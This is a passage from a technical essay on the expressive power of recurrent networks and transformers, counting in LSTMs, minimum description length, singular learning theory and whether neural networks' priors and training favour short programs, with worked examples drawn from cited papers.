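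At fixed precision, a state of k units with b bits each has at most 2^(kb) possible values, so the network is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. An automaton recognises a language, which is a set of strings, if it accepts every string in the set and no others. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages. A network with a separate memory is still a finite automaton if the memory's size is also fixed. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) notes that this applies to the neural Turing machine, a network with a tape that it can read and write.

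A laptop also has finitely many states, and people still call it a universal computer. But its owner can add memory and run the same program on longer inputs, whereas enlarging a recurrent network's state requires training new weights.

### Counting in one cell

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of every string of n a's followed by n b's. No finite automaton recognises it for every n. An automaton with 100 states must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's between 0 and 100, and from then on the same remaining input gives the same result in both cases.

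Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can count the letters in a single memory cell. The cell's value c changes with each symbol according to

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t.

The gate f controls how much of the cell's old value to keep, and the gate i controls how much of the new value g to add. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both are at 1, and g is +1 for an a and −1 for a b. As the network reads aaabbb, the cell's value goes through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The network accepts if the cell ends at 0 and no a has followed a b. Other cells can detect whether an a has followed a b.

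Counting needs much less precision than a stack, because counting to n takes only about log₂ n binary digits, whereas n pushes take about 2n. A cell stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones to 16.8 million before the next increment is lost to rounding. The GRU, a popular alternative to the LSTM, can't count this way because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, which keeps the state within that range. A network that answers as it reads can use two counters to recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but no number of counters will let it recognise palindromes, which require it to remember the order of the symbols.

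In a trained LSTM, the gates usually stop a little short of 1 and the steps are uneven. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. After n a's and n b's, it stands at 0.01n instead of 0. Suppose the network accepts a string when the final value is less than 0.49 (half a downward step) from zero. It then handles every n up to 48 correctly. With 50 a's and 50 b's, the cell ends at 0.50 and the network rejects a correct string. With 50 a's and 51 b's, it ends at −0.48 and the network accepts an incorrect one. A test on strings of up to 40 a's would not reveal these errors.

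Weiss and colleagues' LSTM failed in this way. They trained it on strings aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100, and it generalised correctly up to n = 256. After that it began rejecting valid strings and accepting strings with one b too many. If it also treated values within half a step of zero as zero, a drift of about 0.002 per pair of letters would explain the failure. Their GRU began accepting strings with an extra b at n = 39, well within its training range.

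### Transformers and chain of thought

A transformer processes all the positions in a layer in parallel, and the layers one after another. A 50-layer transformer therefore does 50 rounds of computation to produce its next symbol, whether the text is ten symbols long or ten thousand. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) summarises proofs that this fixed number of rounds restricts transformers to problems that shallow circuits can solve. Shallow circuits are networks of logic gates that stay only a few gates deep as the input grows.

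One example is deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. One round of computation can join neighbouring links into paths of two, and the next can join those into paths of four, so a path of 1,000 links takes about ten rounds. A transformer can solve this problem for inputs of any length if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If some widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory are true, a fixed depth is not enough.

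A long enough chain of thought removes this limit. The transformer writes intermediate symbols before its answer and reads them back, so each symbol gives it another full pass through its layers. If the number of symbols can grow polynomially with the input length, the same model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows, again assuming a standard conjecture, that the model cannot solve some of these problems if the number of symbols grows only logarithmically.

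Transformers are Turing-complete when there is no limit on the length of their chain of thought, but the early proofs required a larger model for longer inputs. According to the survey in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some constructions store values such as 1/i at position i, and distinguishing 1/i from 1/(i + 1) takes more digits as i grows. Another proof has the transformer imitate a recurrent network and relies on Siegelmann and Sontag's result.

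Li and Wang removed this requirement. They proved that for any Turing machine, some transformer with a fixed number of weights at a fixed precision can simulate it on inputs of every length, if the context window is long enough. Their proof uses a Post machine, which has a finite set of rules and a queue. The machine reads a symbol from the front of the queue, writes one at the back, and stores a Turing machine's tape by cycling it through the queue.

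A single-layer transformer can simulate the machine by using its context window as the queue. Each symbol the transformer writes records a tape symbol and the state of the simulated machine. At every step, attention retrieves the oldest symbol in the window, and the rest of the layer looks up the rule for that symbol and the current machine state. The transformer then writes the result at the end of the window, and the oldest symbol drops out.

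Li and Wang also proved that this correspondence is exact. Up to constant factors, a fixed transformer with a window of length s(n) solves the same yes-or-no problems as a Turing machine with s(n) cells of tape:

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The simulation is slow because the transformer has to cycle through the tape repeatedly. For a computation that takes a million steps on 1,000 cells, it must write on the order of a billion symbols. In principle, the simulated program could be Leonid Levin's universal search, which tries all programs in parallel.

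The theorem depends on conditions that real transformers do not meet. The signal that marks the oldest position has to be reset for each window length, although a simple formula gives the new setting. The proof also uses attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, whereas real transformers give every position some weight. If the right position scores 10 points higher than all the others, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of each other position. It then gets 96 per cent of the attention in a window of 1,000 symbols but only 18 per cent in a window of 100,000. A mechanism that works well at the training length can therefore become less precise at greater lengths. With a fixed window, the transformer is again a finite automaton, though an extremely large one, because the window has only finitely many possible contents.

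Li and Wang chose the weights by hand, so their construction does not show that training would find them. *Ask, and it shall be given* also notes that the existence of the transformer it constructs does not mean that training will produce it.

### What training finds

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks to see how well automata theory predicts what networks learn. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require. Regular tasks need only a finite set of states, context-free tasks need a stack, context-sensitive tasks need a tape about as long as the input, and tasks at the highest level need an unlimited tape.

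Delétang and colleagues compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers with two recurrent networks that had added memory, one with a stack and the other with a tape. They trained all of them on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. The score is the percentage of output symbols the network got right, averaged over the test lengths. They reported the best of ten random starts because they wanted to know whether a design could learn the right algorithm at all. They counted a score of at least 90 per cent as success. The table gives the scores on six of the tasks. Guessing scores about 20 per cent on bucket sort and 50 per cent on the others.

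| Task | Level | Simple recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
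| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

The recurrent networks mostly fit the hierarchy. The simple ones solved all four regular tasks and nothing else. Those with a stack also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and those with a tape also solved four of the seven context-sensitive ones. Some of the exceptions make sense. Bucket sort can be done by counting how often each symbol occurs, which suits an LSTM, and multiplication takes more steps than any of these networks had. The networks that failed still failed with more training data, even when they could fit the training data perfectly.

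Delétang and colleagues also examined the internal workings of some of the successful networks. On parity, the states of a simple recurrent network fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. To reverse a string, the network with a stack pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them off. These observations are evidence of how the networks computed their answers, although the researchers did not alter the states to check that the outputs changed accordingly.

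The transformers did not fit the hierarchy. They failed three of the four regular tasks, including parity, which is often hard to learn by gradient descent. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the position signals are the cause, because they take on unfamiliar values in longer inputs. In a transformer trained on lengths up to 40, first-layer activity looked similar at length 50 but completely different at length 150. None of the five position encodings they tried solved the problem. LSTMs have no position signals, and Grau-Moya and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on a simpler statistical source generalised from 256 symbols to 1,024.

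In the main experiments, the transformers received the whole input followed by blank slots and filled in the answer without writing intermediate steps. They were therefore fixed-depth transformers of the kind that the circuit results describe, so these results do not show what a transformer can do with chain of thought. Delétang and colleagues also acknowledge that when a network failed, there might have been weights that solved the task but that training did not find.

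### Does the loss favour the correct network?

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) hand-built an LSTM that gives the correct probabilities for aⁿbⁿ at every n, so the right weights exist. The network has three memory cells, one of which counts. Many of its weights are 127, which is large enough to push the gates fully open or shut.

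They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random start and the methods for preventing overfitting. The best one trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73, its count had leaked enough that it accepted strings with one b too few. On test strings with n up to 1,500, it correctly predicted 77.3 per cent of the symbols that the earlier part of the string determines.

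Fixing this would barely reduce the training loss. Each additional pair of letters in a string has a probability of 0.7, so n reaches 73 in about one in 200 billion strings. The hand-built network and the best trained one have the same average training loss, 0.358. Another network, which Lan and colleagues trained without early stopping, overfits the sample, so its loss is lower, at 0.357, but its accuracy is only 65 per cent.

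Engineers often prevent such overfitting by adding a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). Under either penalty, the hand-built network scores far worse than the trained one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the builders chose the value 127 and a perfect network with smaller weights would score better. Lan and colleagues concede that one might exist outside the regions they searched, since they explored the loss only near each network, along two random directions.

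They propose replacing the penalty with minimum description length (MDL), which scores a network by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to describe the data with its help:

|H| + |D : H|.

The second term is the network's log loss on the data. For the first, they write each weight as a fraction and encode the numerator and denominator. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, whereas 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57. A penalty on weight size would be lower for the second weight because it is smaller, even though it holds more information and could store chance features of the sample. Of the objectives they compared, only MDL reached its minimum within the explored neighbourhood at the hand-built network.

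MDL is closely related to Solomonoff induction, but it selects one hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, and it avoids uncomputability by considering only networks instead of all programs. The code for the weights has to be chosen, just as the universal machine does in Solomonoff induction, and under this code 127 counts as fairly simple. Earlier, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used MDL to find small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, addition and other tasks. Many of these networks had perfect accuracy, and the researchers could prove that they were correct on every input.

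Gradient descent cannot minimise this score because the length of a weight's code does not change smoothly. Changing a weight from 2/5 to 0.4001, for example, lengthens its code from 13 bits to 55. Abudy, Well and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025). The algorithm makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score best. They started from perfect networks for six small languages, including nested brackets and a fragment of English, to test whether optimising each objective would preserve them.

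When the algorithm could change both the wiring and the weights, MDL gave a test loss within about 2 per cent of the best possible on every language. With no penalty, the loss reached 39 per cent above the best possible on the English fragment. But on that fragment, MDL replaced the perfect 870-bit network with a 414-bit one that gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur.

Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent without MDL, starting from the perfect networks for three of the languages. All three networks drifted away, which they take as evidence that the standard objectives are at fault. But the effect on test loss was small. With no penalty, the loss ended at most 1 per cent above the optimum, and one network had started 0.8 per cent above it. The networks' descriptions grew far more, from 274 bits to 5,524 for aⁿbⁿ. Because the test weights strings by their probability, failures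 on very long strings would barely change the loss, so these runs do not show how far the drifted networks could still count.

### Failures that program length does not predict

On most universal machines, Solomonoff induction would learn aⁿbⁿ easily, because a program that counts exactly is short. A program that counts correctly only up to 72 needs extra bits to specify where it fails. Training an LSTM, by contrast, usually produces an inexact counter, since an exact one requires gates that are fully open or shut.

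The scores of Delétang and colleagues also count against the idea that program length alone determines what a network will learn. The simple recurrent network scored 100 per cent on parity and 28 per cent on bucket sort, while the transformer scored 52 and 92 per cent. On any one universal machine, either parity or sorting has the shorter program, so ranking the tasks by program length must give the wrong order for one of the two architectures. Choosing a different machine for each architecture could fix the rankings, but then the architecture, rather than program length, would explain the scores.

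Some of these failures follow from limits that Solomonoff induction leaves out, and we can predict before training where they will occur. For example, a recurrent network with a 1,000-bit state cannot reliably reverse random strings of 2,000 bits, whatever its weights, although the program for reversing a string is very short. Speed priors do not capture this limit either, since they penalize running time and reversing a string is fast. The failure at n = 73 has a different cause, because an LSTM of the same size can count exactly. Both networks are possible under the theory of computation, so the explanation has to come from the loss and the way training searches for weights.

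Ebtekar and colleagues argue that attention and reasoning modes are rapidly moving the leading models towards universal computation. Li and Wang's theorem supports this as a claim about what such models can express, and it implies that the length of the context window is the main remaining limit on their memory. But the theorem does not guarantee that a model trained on short problems will learn a procedure that still works when the window is full.

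## Do a network's weights favour simple programs before training begins?

Engineers usually start training from random weights, and a network with random weights already computes some function. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Choosing weights at random therefore means choosing a function at random from an implicit prior. If this prior favoured short programs, Solomonoff induction would capture something true about networks, and people could use it to argue about how networks generalise, or even which goals they acquire.

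A single unit with two inputs can show a bias towards simple functions. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let the unit output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them give "always 0" and four give "always 1". Eleven other functions, such as "x₁ and x₂", have one setting each, and the last three of the 16 possible functions have none. A random draw therefore favours the constant functions, which are also the simplest. But the counts depend on more than simplicity. "Always 0" has three times as many settings as "always 1" only because a sum of exactly zero gives an output of 0. The unit can also compute "x₁ and x₂" with these settings, but not its negation.

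### Unread bits and idle weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to connect this kind of counting with Solomonoff's theory. SLT is singular learning theory, explained below, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction. An earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, makes the strongest form of the claim, that Bayesian learning on a transformer or recurrent network, starting from a uniform prior over the weights, is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. Bushnaq has since added a note that the sketch contains many mistakes and that the later post replaces it.

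Solomonoff's prior explicitly penalises longer programs, but giving equal weight to all strings of a fixed length produces the same preference for short ones. Suppose we give every 20-bit string equal weight and run each as a program. A program that needs 5 bits ignores the other 15, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings behave identically. A program that needs 9 bits has 2¹¹ = 2,048 such strings. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 in favour of the shorter program, as in the earlier example with programs of these lengths. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq calls the ignored bits "garbage bits".

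A simple function might require specific values for only a few of a network's weights and leave the rest free, while a complicated one requires them for nearly all. The simple function would then fill an exponentially larger share of the space of weights, so a uniform prior over weights would favour it, just as a uniform prior over long programs favours short ones.

Bushnaq needs four assumptions to get from this analogy to the claim in the sketch. The data must be efficiently predictable, meaning that some program within the limits on time and memory predicts them well. He has no explanation for why so much real data seem to be like this. The learner must be Bayesian and assign a probability to every setting of the weights, which gradient descent does not do. Whether training still behaves like a draw from this prior is a separate question. The network must be able to run any program within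 the limits, as recurrent networks and transformers with chain of thought can. Finally, running a program of ℓ bits must fix only about ℓ bits' worth of weights, so that the others can take almost any value without disrupting the computation.

### What the bound guarantees

Bushnaq proves a bound that needs only the second of these assumptions. Suppose a learner receives N inputs in turn and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. Pick any setting of the weights, w\*, and any tolerance ε. Then

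expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w\* + C(w\*, ε) + Nε,

where each loss is the total log loss in bits over the N labels. The quantity C(w\*, ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of a volume. This is the fraction of all weight settings whose log-probabilities for the labels stay within ε of those of w\* on every possible input.

The probability a Bayesian learner gives to the whole list of labels is the average of the probabilities given by each weight setting, weighted by the prior. Dropping every setting except those that agree with w\* to within ε bits per label can only lower this average. Each remaining setting gives the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives, and together they hold a share 2^(−C) of the prior. Taking logarithms gives the bound. For example, if the settings that agree with w\* to within 0.01 bits per label fill one part in 2³⁰⁰ of the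 space, then over 10,000 labels the learner loses at most 300 + 100 = 400 bits more than w\*, or 0.04 bits per label.

Unlike the usual results in singular learning theory, this bound does not require the inputs to be independent draws from a fixed source. If someone trains an image classifier on animals photographed outdoors and then shows it animals indoors, the bound still covers the total loss. It doesn't limit how the 400 bits are spread, so all of the extra loss could come after the switch. Still, guarantees that hold under such a change are rare in machine learning, and this one is the main thing Bushnaq hoped to carry over from Solomonoff induction.

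The bound is also the standard dominance property of any Bayesian mixture, with a volume in place of a prior weight. It does not involve programs or simplicity. Bushnaq notes that his definition of a neural network is loose enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

Two conjectures would connect learning over programs to learning over a network's weights. The first is that a learner that uses time- and memory-limited programs predicts nearly as well as any setting of the network's weights, with an extra loss of about C(w\*, ε) plus the length of a program that simulates the network. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer can simulate any network to whatever precision we like. The second is that the Bayesian network predicts nearly as well as any program within those limits, with an extra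 loss of about the program's length plus a fixed amount for setting up a universal machine inside the network. The second is the one that would make the network's prior resemble a universal prior, but Bushnaq labels it "Likely false for arbitrary NN architectures".

At first he expected it to hold for any architecture that can emulate a limited universal machine. He had trouble proving it for transformers with chain of thought because of the unused weights. A Turing machine never reads its garbage bits, but every weight in a transformer takes part in the computation, and it is hard to keep the unused ones from interfering whatever their values. His attempts kept producing a bound in which the program's length is multiplied by a factor greater than 1.

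Such a factor matters more as programs get longer. If it were 2, a 5-bit program would count as 10 bits and a 9-bit program as 18, so the odds between them would be 256 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. The order of preference would survive, but the bound on extra loss for a million-bit predictor would rise by another million. Translating between two universal machines, by contrast, adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the program. The factor might also differ from program to program, in which case even the order could change.

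### What random networks compute

We can also examine the prior directly by drawing random weights and seeing which functions the network computes. Ebtekar and colleagues cite two such lines of work as signs that networks have the kind of simplicity bias that matters for universal computation.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis did the basic experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their small network took seven bits as input, passed them through two hidden layers of 40 units and output one bit. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so we can write any function the network computes as a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up repeatedly, though if all were equally likely, no sample a computer could draw would be expected to contain the same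 function twice. The strings of these repeated functions were simple as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity, a standard compression measure.

The relation they propose is an upper bound on each function's probability that falls exponentially as the function's complexity rises. Complex functions must therefore be rare, but simple functions can be rare too. This is weaker than Solomonoff's prior, which guarantees every short program a minimum weight. Bushnaq's two conjectures differ in the same way, and the lower bound is again the part that is missing.

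Fewer than one in 100 million of the 2¹²⁸ functions have a description of 100 bits or less in any given language, so a mild preference for simple functions would still leave most of the probability on complicated ones. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the total. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis report a bias of just this strength in networks that classify Boolean inputs, and argue that it accounts for much of their success on structured data.

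Mingard and his colleagues also deliberately changed the prior. Some networks have an ordered regime, in which similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, and a chaotic regime, in which small differences grow. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution can push a network into the chaotic regime, which weakens its preference for simple functions. So the bias depends on both the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights. Bushnaq's derivation still works with a Gaussian prior instead of a uniform one, but the volumes change, and so do the functions the prior favours. Choosing the scale of the initial weights is therefore somewhat like choosing the universal machine, except that an engineer sets the scale before training and anyone can look it up.

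These experiments are good evidence that the parameter-function map is very uneven and that the common functions are compressible. They are weaker evidence about programs in particular, because they use a compression measure in place of program length. The functions also have only seven input bits, so even an inefficient implementation cannot be very large, and a preference for short programs would look much the same as a preference for small circuits.

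### A wide network that imitates a narrow one

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), identifies one source of the bias in ordinary layered networks. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the paper proves that functions a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings. If such a function generated the data, a random weight setting that fits the data will typically generalise well.

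A simplified calculation shows why. A network with 50 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has 5,200 weights, because each unit has 50 incoming weights, a threshold and one outgoing weight. Suppose each weight can take eight values, one of them zero, so that it holds 3 bits. Specifying the whole network then takes 15,600 bits. A function that needs only three units requires the right values for their 156 weights and zeros for the outgoing weights of the other 97 units. That is 253 weights, or 759 bits. The remaining 4,947 weights can have any values, because they feed units that are switched off. The function's probability under random weights is therefore at least 2^(−759), far higher than the 2^(−15,600) probability of any one setting of all the weights.

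This affects how many examples a learner needs. A function that is wrong on one input in ten fits m random examples with probability 0.9^m. With 5,100 examples, the settings that fit the data but are wrong at least that often have, on average, less than a ten-thousandth of the volume of the settings that compute the right function. A random setting that fits the data is then almost sure to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. If the function had required particular values for all 5,200 weights, the same argument would have needed about 103,000 examples.

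Each idle unit takes 3 bits here because it has to be switched off. This is a mild form of the interference that delayed Bushnaq's proof. It is tolerable in a network with one hidden layer, where one zero switches off a whole unit. Nobody has shown how to keep the number of bits so low in a transformer that has to emulate a computer for thousands of steps.

In this example, most weights of a network that computes a simple function look random, because nothing constrains them. Measuring the compressibility of weights is therefore different from measuring a function's volume. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) measured compressibility in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*. They trained networks with two-valued weights on shrunken images of handwritten digits, with 200 runs for each network size, and estimated the algorithmic complexity of small blocks of weights.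 Their estimate followed the training loss more closely than entropy, a purely statistical measure, did. This may be evidence about how training changes weights, but it doesn't show which functions random weights favour.

### Singular learning theory

We can count settings when weights take only eight values, but real weights vary almost continuously, so we have to measure volumes instead. The answer then depends on how closely we want two settings to agree. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies these volumes. *SLT for AI Safety*, written by researchers who work on the theory, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics in which the key to deep learning is the geometry of the loss and of the parameter-function map, especially their degeneracies. These are directions in which the weights can move with little or no effect.

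Take a network with a single weight w whose loss is lowest at w = 0. If the loss near that point is w² and we tolerate a loss of up to 0.0001, w can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of width 0.2. The best weight and the lowest loss are the same in both cases, but the second interval is ten times as wide. Tightening the tolerance to 0.00000001 shrinks the first interval a hundredfold, to 0.0002, and the second only tenfold, to 0.02.

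In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. When measured around a particular solution, it is called the local learning coefficient. Each time ε is halved, it takes λ more bits to specify the solution. If each of d weights adds its own squared term to the loss, λ is d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, so if the loss is w₁² and a second weight is unused, λ is still 1/2. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of weights that affect the loss, where weights with a weaker effect, such as w in w⁴, count as less than one.

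The coefficient enters a formula for the free energy of a region of weights, which is minus the natural logarithm of the total weight that a Bayesian learner's prior and data together give the region. After n examples, it is approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learner prefers regions with lower free energy. To see where the second term comes from, notice that settings whose average loss is within 1/n of the best lose at most one unit of log loss over n examples, so the data barely distinguish them. They fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

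This resembles the minimum description length score from the previous section, with nL in place of the description length of the data and λ log n in place of that of the network. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 100, but the second has an average loss lower by 0.01. After 10,000 examples, the second region's better fit lowers its score by 100 units relative to the first, while its extra complexity raises it by 90 × log 10,000, or about 829, so the learner overwhelmingly favours the simpler region. The two scores are equal at around 104,000 examples. After a million, the learner overwhelmingly favours the second region, because its better fit lowers its score by 10,000 units and its extra complexity raises it by only about 1,243.

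Nobody can calculate such volumes exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by sampling. They begin at a trained solution w\* and take many small steps that combine a gradient step with random noise, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. A gentle pull towards w\* keeps the walk from wandering off. They then record how far the average loss L during the walk lies above the loss at w\*, and compute

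λ ≈ nβ × (average of L during the walk − L at w\*),

where β, usually 1/log n, sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise.

The two one-weight losses show why this works. If nβ is 1,000, the walk visits each w with a frequency proportional to e^(−1,000·L). The average value of L over the walk is 0.0005 when L is w² and 0.00025 when L is w⁴. Multiplying by 1,000 gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4. A solution with more room around it lets the noise push the weights further before the loss rises. In a large network, the result depends on the size of the steps, the strength of the pull and the length of the walk, and a walk that is too short will miss some of the room around the solution. The formulas hold strictly only in the limit of infinite data, though Bushnaq says in *From SLT to AIT* that they seem, perhaps, to work well on finite data much of the time.

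A low learning coefficient does not guarantee how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. The volume in singular learning theory includes every setting that does well on average over the training distribution, whereas C(w\*, ε) in Bushnaq's bound counts only settings that agree with w\* on all inputs. Many settings that give the same outputs for animals outdoors give different outputs for animals indoors, so the second volume should be smaller and the corresponding number of bits at least as large. This second number is more useful for predicting failures, but how much larger it is in real networks and whether sampling could estimate it are open questions.

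### When the weights are a program

In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani apply singular learning theory to Turing machines. Programs are discrete, so one cannot change a program by an arbitrarily small amount and see how much the loss rises. They therefore replace each symbol in a machine's code with a probability distribution over symbols. These noisy codes form a smooth space, and every ordinary Turing machine is a point in it.

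They use the negative log-likelihood of the data as the loss, and show that machines that solve the task sit at critical points, where the slope is zero. They then relate the shape of the loss around such a point to how errors in the code combine to affect the output. For instance, if the machine never uses some part of its code, errors there do no harm and the loss is flat in that direction, which is the smooth counterpart of a garbage bit. The loss can therefore have different shapes around two machines that compute the same function, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm to another even if their outputs never differ. This bears on the mechanism claim, since the geometry here carries information about how a machine works that its behaviour does not.

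These theorems, though, concern a space of noisy Turing machine codes that contains no neural networks. The work defines precisely what it would mean for the learning coefficient to reflect a program's structure. To extend this to a trained transformer, someone would still have to show that its weights are arranged enough like the code of such a machine.

### Short programs and huge circuits

A more basic reason to doubt that networks in general favour short programs is that a standard feedforward network has no loops. A program can use a loop to repeat the same few instructions a million times, but a feedforward network passes information through its layers once and uses each weight in only one place. In this respect it resembles a circuit of logic gates, and a function with a very short program may need an enormous circuit.

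Parity is the standard example. A program that decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s keeps one bit of memory and flips it at each 1, and the same program works for strings of any length. A circuit for 1,000 inputs has to be connected to all of them, so it needs at least 999 two-input gates, and a circuit for 2,000 inputs needs at least 1,999.

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, compared how many examples two idealised learners need to become accurate, leaving aside the computation needed to find a program or circuit. One learner picks the shortest program that fits the examples, and the other picks the circuit with the shortest description. On parity, the number of examples the first learner needs stays below a fixed limit however long the strings are, while the number the second needs grows almost in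 proportion to their length. With too few examples, the smallest circuit that fits ignores at least one input bit, and because parity depends on every bit, such a circuit is right exactly half the time.

If programs may run for as long as they like, the gap for inputs of n bits can grow at least as fast as 2ⁿ/n. Pinon and colleagues prove this using a function whose short program searches through all functions on n bits until it finds one that no small circuit can approximate. The search takes far too long for any real learner to meet such a function. The gap is far smaller when running time is limited, because a circuit of roughly t log t gates can simulate t steps of a Turing machine. When the time limit is n^c, the advantage that Pinon and colleagues' method could establish for programs is at most about n^c log² n.

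No one knows whether the gap within polynomial time is ever worse than proportional to n. A proof that it never is would also prove that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. In the other direction, circuits never gain more than a constant factor over programs by the same measure, because a program can simulate any circuit. This asymmetry fits Bushnaq's guess that his first conjecture is true and the second is false for many architectures.

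Adding a penalty for running time does not make a prior over programs match a prior over circuits either. Under the speed prior described earlier, a program that runs for a million steps is penalised by about 20 extra bits. A circuit that imitates it step by step may need some 20 million gates, each of which has to be described. A prior over circuits can therefore penalise a program almost in proportion to its running time, while a speed prior penalises it only in proportion to the logarithm of that time.

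Pinon and colleagues limit their results to networks that use each weight at most once, and leave recurrent and convolutional networks for later work. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, as a loop does with its instructions, so the kind of simplicity a network favours may depend on its architecture. Delétang and colleagues' parity scores are consistent with this idea, but they could have other explanations. *Proof idea SLT to AIT* makes a similar distinction. It relates the learning coefficient to something like circuit size in plain feedforward networks, and to something closer to program length in recurrent networks and in transformers that feed their output back in as input.

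So for a large class of networks, the natural ideal may be a prior over circuits. Arthur Jacot (2026) gives another reason to think so in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*. He studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. According to Ebtekar and colleagues' summary, he shows that under certain assumptions, one measure of the overall size of such a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Training that minimised this measure while fitting the data would then find something close to the smallest circuit that fits.

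This mechanism differs from the volume argument. It concerns how large the weights have to be, and drawing weights at random does not minimise their size. It is also unclear whether practical training methods minimise the measure, as they would have to for Jacot's result to apply to the networks people train.

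## Does gradient descent find the solutions that such a prior favours?

Gradient descent does not draw solutions at random from the space of weights, so a solution could fill much of that space and still never turn up in training. Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob made this objection to an early, informal version of Bushnaq's argument. Because training moves in small steps, each stretch of its path has to lower the loss. Hänni gave the example of evolution, which struggles to produce a wheel because it mostly keeps changes that help immediately, even though the wheel is a simple idea that people can reach by thinking about what they need. Vaintrob added that training favours the most efficient solution only among those that slightly modify the current one.

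Bushnaq agreed that much depends on what training can find, and said he had offered a simplified first approximation. He also pointed out that a learner can move locally from one second to the next and still explore widely, because what it has learned so far affects which problems it works on next.

### A short rule that training can hardly find

Suppose the inputs are random strings of 51 bits, and the label is the parity of ten particular bits, which the learner has to identify. There are about 12.8 billion sets of ten, so specifying the right one takes only about 34 bits, and a program that computes the label is short. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 45 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is below one in 2,000, so a Bayesian learner that considered all these sets would almost certainly know the rule.

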